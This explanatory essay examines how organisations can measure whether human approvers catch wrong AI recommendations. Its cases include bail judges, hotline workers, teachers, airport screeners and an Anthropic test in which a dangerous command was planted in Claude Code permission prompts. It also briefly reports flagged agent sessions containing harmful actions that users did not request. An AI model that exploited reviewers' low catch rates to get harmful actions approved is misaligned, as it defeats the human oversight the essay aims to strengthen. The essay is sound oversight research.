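In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The association has a fair point that a doctor often can't verify the data a system used. In an Alabama case about a heart-screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause can protect a vendor even if the doctor had no chance of finding the error.

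A badly worded liability shield could strengthen the incentive to agree with the AI. If doctors were protected whenever they followed a wrong recommendation but could still lose a lawsuit for rejecting a right one, agreeing would always be legally safer. A law meant to support doctors' judgment would also have to protect them when they reasonably disagree.

### Targets for agreeing with the algorithm

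An employer can penalise an approver for refusing a recommendation long before a patient sues. The algorithm nH Predict estimates how long patients will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate, and later within 1%. The families of two patients who had died sued the same month, alleging that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the estimates.

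UnitedHealth replied that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It described the estimates as a guide to the care a patient may need, and said it based coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue claims that the insurer had broken its contract and acted in bad faith, because it had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He did not rule on whether the alleged targets existed or what effect they had.

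If the report is accurate, the targets left case managers little room for judgment. For an estimated stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so a case manager who gave one patient an extra day would miss the target. If the target applied to her average, she could give one patient that day only by shortening other patients' stays. She could not correct estimates that were too short for most of her patients, however good her evidence. An auditor should therefore compare an approver's written authority with her performance targets, because the targets may prevent her from using that authority.

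### Four conditions and the evidence for them

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen propose four conditions for meaningful oversight of medical AI. As Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them, clinicians must know the system, have enough time to check its output, be allowed to challenge it and be able to step in when it is wrong. Researchers have tested some of these conditions much more than others.

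| Condition | Evidence that it affects how people handle wrong advice | Necessary for catching errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Training reduced some errors, but accuracy figures alone did little | No, if the approver can check the case herself |
| Time | Countdown timers increased over-reliance on average | Yes, up to the minimum the evidence requires |
| Authority | Mock-jury experiments measure blame, not approvers' decisions | Yes |
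| Ability to intervene | People corrected fewer errors when correcting took more effort | Yes |

A reviewer's authority is hard to separate from the burden of saying no. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* reports an experiment, published in November 2026, that changed people's authority and their opportunities to intervene at the same time. It also measured only how responsible participants thought the human was. A better experiment would give comparable reviewers the same wrong recommendations and vary only the burden of refusing them.

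Knowledge of the system is the least essential of the four. The hospital pharmacist needs to know pharmacology to find a wrong dose, but doesn't need to know how the software calculated it. Knowledge of the subject therefore also belongs on the list, unless the system makes its mistakes easy to see, as when a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall.

Leaving aside lucky rejections, an approver has to do two things to stop a wrong recommendation:

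catch rate = P(recognises the error) × P(refuses, having recognised it)

A reviewer stops a wrong recommendation only if she recognises the error and then refuses to approve it. Suppose she recognises 80% of errors but refuses only half of the recommendations she knows are wrong, because her manager queries every refusal. She then stops 40% of errors. Training that raised recognition to 90% would increase this only to 45%. If the manager stopped querying refusals and she refused 80% of the recommendations she knew were wrong, she would stop 64% of errors without any training.

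The conditions make both steps possible but don't guarantee either. The claims reviewer who always defers could have all of them and still approve everything, because she chooses not to act on her disagreements. An organisation could measure the second step separately by letting approvers privately record any doubts about each decision and promising that managers would see only totals. If reviewers doubted 12% of recommendations and rejected 2%, more training in spotting errors would probably be the wrong remedy. With such a record, Southern Peru's committee would have registered a doubt about more than a billion dollars in June 2004, four months before it approved the deal.

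## Override rates and planted errors

Most organisations can already count how often their approvers reject a recommendation. This override rate is easy to collect because nobody has to know which recommendations were wrong, but it counts good and bad rejections alike. Planting errors takes more work. The organisation then knows which recommendations the approver should reject, so it can directly measure the catch rate, which is the share of them the approver does reject.

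### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose a share *e* of an AI system's recommendations is wrong, and an approver rejects a share *H* of the wrong ones and a share *F* of the right ones. Then

override rate = *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*

The override rate alone does not reveal any of the three. Knowing the system's error rate helps most when overrides are rare, because nobody can catch more errors than she makes overrides:

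catch rate ≤ override rate / AI's error rate

If the system is wrong 5% of the time and a claims reviewer overrides 1% of its recommendations, she catches at most 20% of its errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, recommends comparing the two rates and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is a fair conclusion over thousands of cases, but not always over a few hundred. If a system gets one dose in 100 wrong, there is about a 13% chance that the 200 doses a hospital pharmacist checks contain no errors.

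A high override rate proves even less. Approver C, who rejected recommendations at random, had the same override rate as the careful Approver B.

### Permission prompts and plans

In Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, an AI agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running a command. It can also present a plan for the user to approve. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

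Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex. They may see dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work. But the company acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. If only 3% should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%.

Rejecting a plan can also mean something different from rejecting a command. A user who wants just one step changed may reject a plan to get a new draft, without having found an error. Plans are also easier to judge than long commands for a user who knows what she wants but can't understand the commands.

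By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created rules that approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The remaining prompts should therefore concern less routine commands and reach more careful users, so the 97% approval rate looks somewhat worse.

The override rate can't show whether users catch dangerous commands when those commands are rare. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the safe ones. Their override rate is 3.01% if they catch 14% of the dangerous commands and 3.10% if they catch all of them.

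### Judges who overrode and did worse

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be rearrested, and recommended release or detention. The judges did not simply approve its recommendations. They overrode 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

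A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient, even if she agrees with it about who is risky. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. In signal detection terms, they held the criterion fixed and compared sensitivity. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it by comparing judges who received cases more or less at random.

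At the same release rate, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by flipping a coin.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so their override rates would not have shown which judges were better. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example. They also released fewer people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

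Other research supports the general pattern. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people typically misjudge when to depart from algorithmic advice. One reason may be overconfidence. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information.

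But algorithms don't always do better than judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Seeing the score's recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The two studies concern different tools and decisions, so both results can be right.

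*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, notes that judges in that trial followed the recommendations about 70% of the time. It concludes that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. An override rate of about 30% rules out routine deference, but the judges could have accepted most of the wrong recommendations and rejected many of the right ones.

Whether an override is good also depends on what it is for. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research finding that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, following a risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges prevented some of that harm by overriding it.

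### Hotline workers who overrode the right scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a planted-error test. Workers on a child-welfare hotline there use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the data behind the score, so the score workers saw was sometimes too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

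The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation that workers could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. They refused 34% of these investigations overall, but 43% of those that the correct score would not have triggered. The nine-point gap slightly understates the difference in refusal rates between wrongly and correctly triggered investigations, because the 34% includes both.

Workers did better when the score they saw was too low. When it was 11 to 15 out of 20, they sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group but only 15% in the second, so the workers seem to have been right to be more concerned about the first group.

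The workers who assessed calls had advantages that the bail judges lacked. The wrong scores came from wrong data, and the workers could see the correct records in another system, whereas a judge who doubts a prediction about a defendant's future has no record to check it against. The workers had also learned to assess calls before the score existed.

The study looked back at past decisions, so it can't show which of these advantages mattered. It also counted a score as wrong when incorrect data had changed it, whether or not the score misjudged the child's actual risk.

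### The same wrong mark with two labels

The source of a recommendation can affect whether people correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI system had. The mark was always wrong. The student deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A list showed whether each of the student's five answers was right, so teachers could work out the correct mark.

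| | Correct mark | Average error in the teacher's mark: colleague's label | Average error: AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark of 5 | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient mark of 5 | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points. Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. Adjusted for differences between teachers, the remaining error was 0.30 points (22%) larger. The AI label made no significant difference for the lenient mark.

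Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh result mainly to how competent and responsible the AI seemed. That explanation is doubtful, because they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying the mark.

The task was easier than real marking, and teachers judged only one exercise each. Even so, the study shows two problems with override rates. A teacher who raises the 5 to a 6 has overridden the recommendation but left most of the error. A single rate can also hide a difference between types of error, such as marks that are too harsh and marks that are too lenient. For the same reason, an insurer would need to test wrongful denials and wrongful payments separately.

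### One dangerous command

Organisations often test oversight with a checklist. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) lists possible items, such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. It contrasts such checks with experiments that measure whether people detect and override wrong outputs. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend inserting known-bad outputs among those awaiting approval and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

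Anthropic ran a large test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

With so many testers, chance could move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. If they did so about 3% of the time, the rate at which real users refuse prompts, then after 50 prompts they were only about two percentage points more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

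Fatigue or habit could explain the fall during a session, but so could differences between testers. Testers who click quickly see more prompts, so those who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Randomly choosing when each tester saw the dangerous command would separate these explanations, but Anthropic did not say whether it did so.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files or projects were at risk, so they had less reason to read each command than developers protecting their own work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Because the company published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, an independent repeat would be useful, ideally with developers working on their own code.

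Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This confirms that people sometimes approve harmful commands, but it doesn't measure how often they catch them, because it leaves out the commands they refused.

The experiment suggests that people approving a stream of prompts often don't review them carefully. It doesn't show that human review is useless. Anthropic wrote in its earlier article that its automated check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

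### Threat images at airports

Airport security officers rarely see a real bomb, so many airports use a system called threat image projection. It inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, then shows the officer whether she found them. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

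Officers catch most of these images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a catch rate of 88% at one European airport and cites rates of about 80% to 90% from earlier studies. The officers can't be fairly compared with the coding testers, who caught 13.6%, because the tasks are so different. Officers examine the image themselves instead of reviewing a recommendation. Finding threats is their job, and they have training, regular feedback and something to lose. But their results show that a low catch rate is not inevitable in repetitive work.

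The 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the planted images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some objects appeared to pass through other items in the bag, and some lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected into a bag.

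This inflated the figure by at most about 6 percentage points. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall ((88 − 34) / 66). A real attacker might still hide a weapon better than weapons were hidden in the realistic images.

### How many planted errors it takes

To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, an organisation needs roughly

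*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

planted errors. For a catch rate of 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is about 92.

| Planted errors | Margin around a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 points |
| 25 | ±19 points |
| 92 | ±10 points |
| 369 | ±5 points |

A reviewer with 300 cases a day, one of them a planted error, will need 92 working days, or more than four months, to review 92 planted errors. At 96 seconds a case, those errors take about two and a half hours of that time. A team of 20 would reach the same total in a week, but the result would be a team average, which could hide a few members who catch none of the errors.

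Identifying a reviewer who approves recommendations without checking them takes far fewer planted errors. Someone who catches 60% of errors has only a 1% chance of missing five in a row. But an insurer that tests 200 such reviewers should expect about two to miss all five by chance, so it should plant more errors before accusing anyone.

A reviewer's catch rate still has to be compared with how often she rejects right recommendations. Her override rate is an average of how often she rejects wrong and right recommendations, so if her catch rate is higher than her override rate, she must reject right recommendations less often than the override rate. The catch rate minus the override rate is therefore a minimum for the difference that measures independent judgment. For Approver B, the minimum is 60% − 4.9%, or about 55 points, and the true difference was 58.

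Where software checks the recommendations before a person does, the organisation should also report each layer's results separately. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. That is the right measure of overall safety, but it can be low even when the reviewers miss most of the flaws that reach them. If the monitors caught 90% of flaws and people caught only 13.6% of the rest, fewer than 9% would get through.

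### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A catch rate describes how well particular people find particular errors with the tools they have. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) state in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, the overseer's ability to identify them and whether she can intervene effectively. A test with obvious errors will overstate how many subtle ones the same reviewer would catch.

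A test with easy planted errors is still useful if a reviewer does badly. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so the same testers would probably have missed even more if the commands had been subtle. Easy errors can also help compare reviewers. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners who find more planted images also do better in a certification test.

The best source of planted errors is the system's own past mistakes, such as denials that an insurer reversed on appeal. People who invent errors tend not to include omissions, which are the hardest kind to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested how many AI reviewers could find. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven, all of which were places where Litvak had deleted information. The test did not involve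 human reviewers, but people also struggle to notice what is missing from an AI summary.

A planted error should also look like the system's normal output. If the software usually displays a confidence score, the planted recommendation should have a typical one. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI seemed confident, so a low score could prompt a closer check than most real errors get.

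### Alertness and rare errors

People may look harder when they know a test is coming. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had read that the AI could make mistakes said afterwards they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. These figures are self-reports rather than catch rates, but they suggest that a one-week audit with advance notice would overstate how well reviewers normally catch errors. Planting errors at unpredictable times all year makes the extra alertness part of reviewers' normal work.

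The number of planted errors matters too. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they become less inclined to report one. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a special session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work than in the special session, where half the cases were cancers.

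If half the recommendations in a test batch are wrong, the test will therefore overstate a reviewer's usual catch rate. Even a few planted errors can distort the result if real ones are rare. Breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so adding five planted cancers per 1,000 would more than double that rate.

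An organisation can plant errors sparsely and wait longer for a result, as Evans and colleagues did, or it can keep planting them often. Airports deliberately do the latter, because seeing more threats should help screeners find the real ones. The higher measured catch rate is then closer to the true rate for as long as the planting continues.

The rarity effect also means that reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when an AI system is more accurate. In a hypothetical example, a system's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and the reviewers' catch rate drops from 60% to 40%. The errors they approve still fall from 2% to 0.3% of all recommendations, so the people affected are better off even though the reviewers do less to protect them.

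### Keeping approvers' trust

Secret tests can make staff feel that their employer is trying to trap them. An organisation can avoid much of this by telling approvers that it plants errors, but not when, and by letting them know straight after each one whether they caught it. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect that screeners would take their scores more seriously if fewer of the images looked fake.

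How the employer uses the results probably matters more. If a whole team misses the same planted error, the likely cause is the file, the software or the workload, and disciplining individuals would not fix any of them.

Planted errors must also never take effect. Anthropic changed only the words on the screen, so no dangerous command could run. An insurer would need to use an invented patient or a copy of an old claim, and have software intercept the approval before anyone receives a denial letter. Approvers need to report anything suspicious in the usual way, even if they think it is a test. Otherwise someone may recognise a real error, assume it was planted and tell nobody.

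### When a decision comes only once

Planted errors suit work that involves many similar cases. A board that sells its company once cannot provide 92 test decisions, and it would notice a fake merger on its agenda. An alternative is blind re-decision, in which a second qualified person decides the same case from the original evidence without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first approver's verdict.

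Reid and colleagues recommend a similar check for routine work. An organisation takes past cases, has people evaluate them with enough time and resources, and compares their answers with what reviewers caught under a normal workload. The errors are real, so the organisation doesn't have to worry about whether they are realistic. But this is slower than planting errors, because most of the cases contain none. Of the 951 recommendations that Approver B accepted, 20 were wrong, so an organisation that re-decided 100 of them could expect to find about two errors at most.

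A second look can also show which errors the first reader could have avoided. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and Zappa (1995), in *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography*, reviewed earlier mammograms, all reported as negative, from 134 women with breast cancer. They classified 12% as screening errors and found minimal signs of cancer in another 26%. Most of the rest showed nothing that a reader could have found, so it would be wrong for an audit to count all 134 as failures of judgment.

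All of these women had cancer, and anyone who knows that may see signs that would not have stood out at the time. Mixing in mammograms from healthy women, without revealing which are which, would reduce this hindsight bias.

Disagreement between two people doesn't show which of them was wrong, so someone with more time has to settle it. If two careful reviewers working alone would differ on 15% of cases, a second reviewer who disagrees with 15% of an approver's decisions has found nothing unusual. Agreement can also mislead if both people worked from the same incomplete file.

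For a single large decision, blind re-decision tests the decision better than it tests the person who made it. If the second person also favours a merger, the merger is more likely to be sound, but the first approver might also have approved a bad one. To test whether its committee would catch a bad proposal, an organisation could give it an old one with a known flaw, disguised so that nobody recognises it. Members who knew it was an exercise would probably look harder than usual, so missing the flaw would be stronger evidence of poor reviewing than finding it would be of good reviewing.
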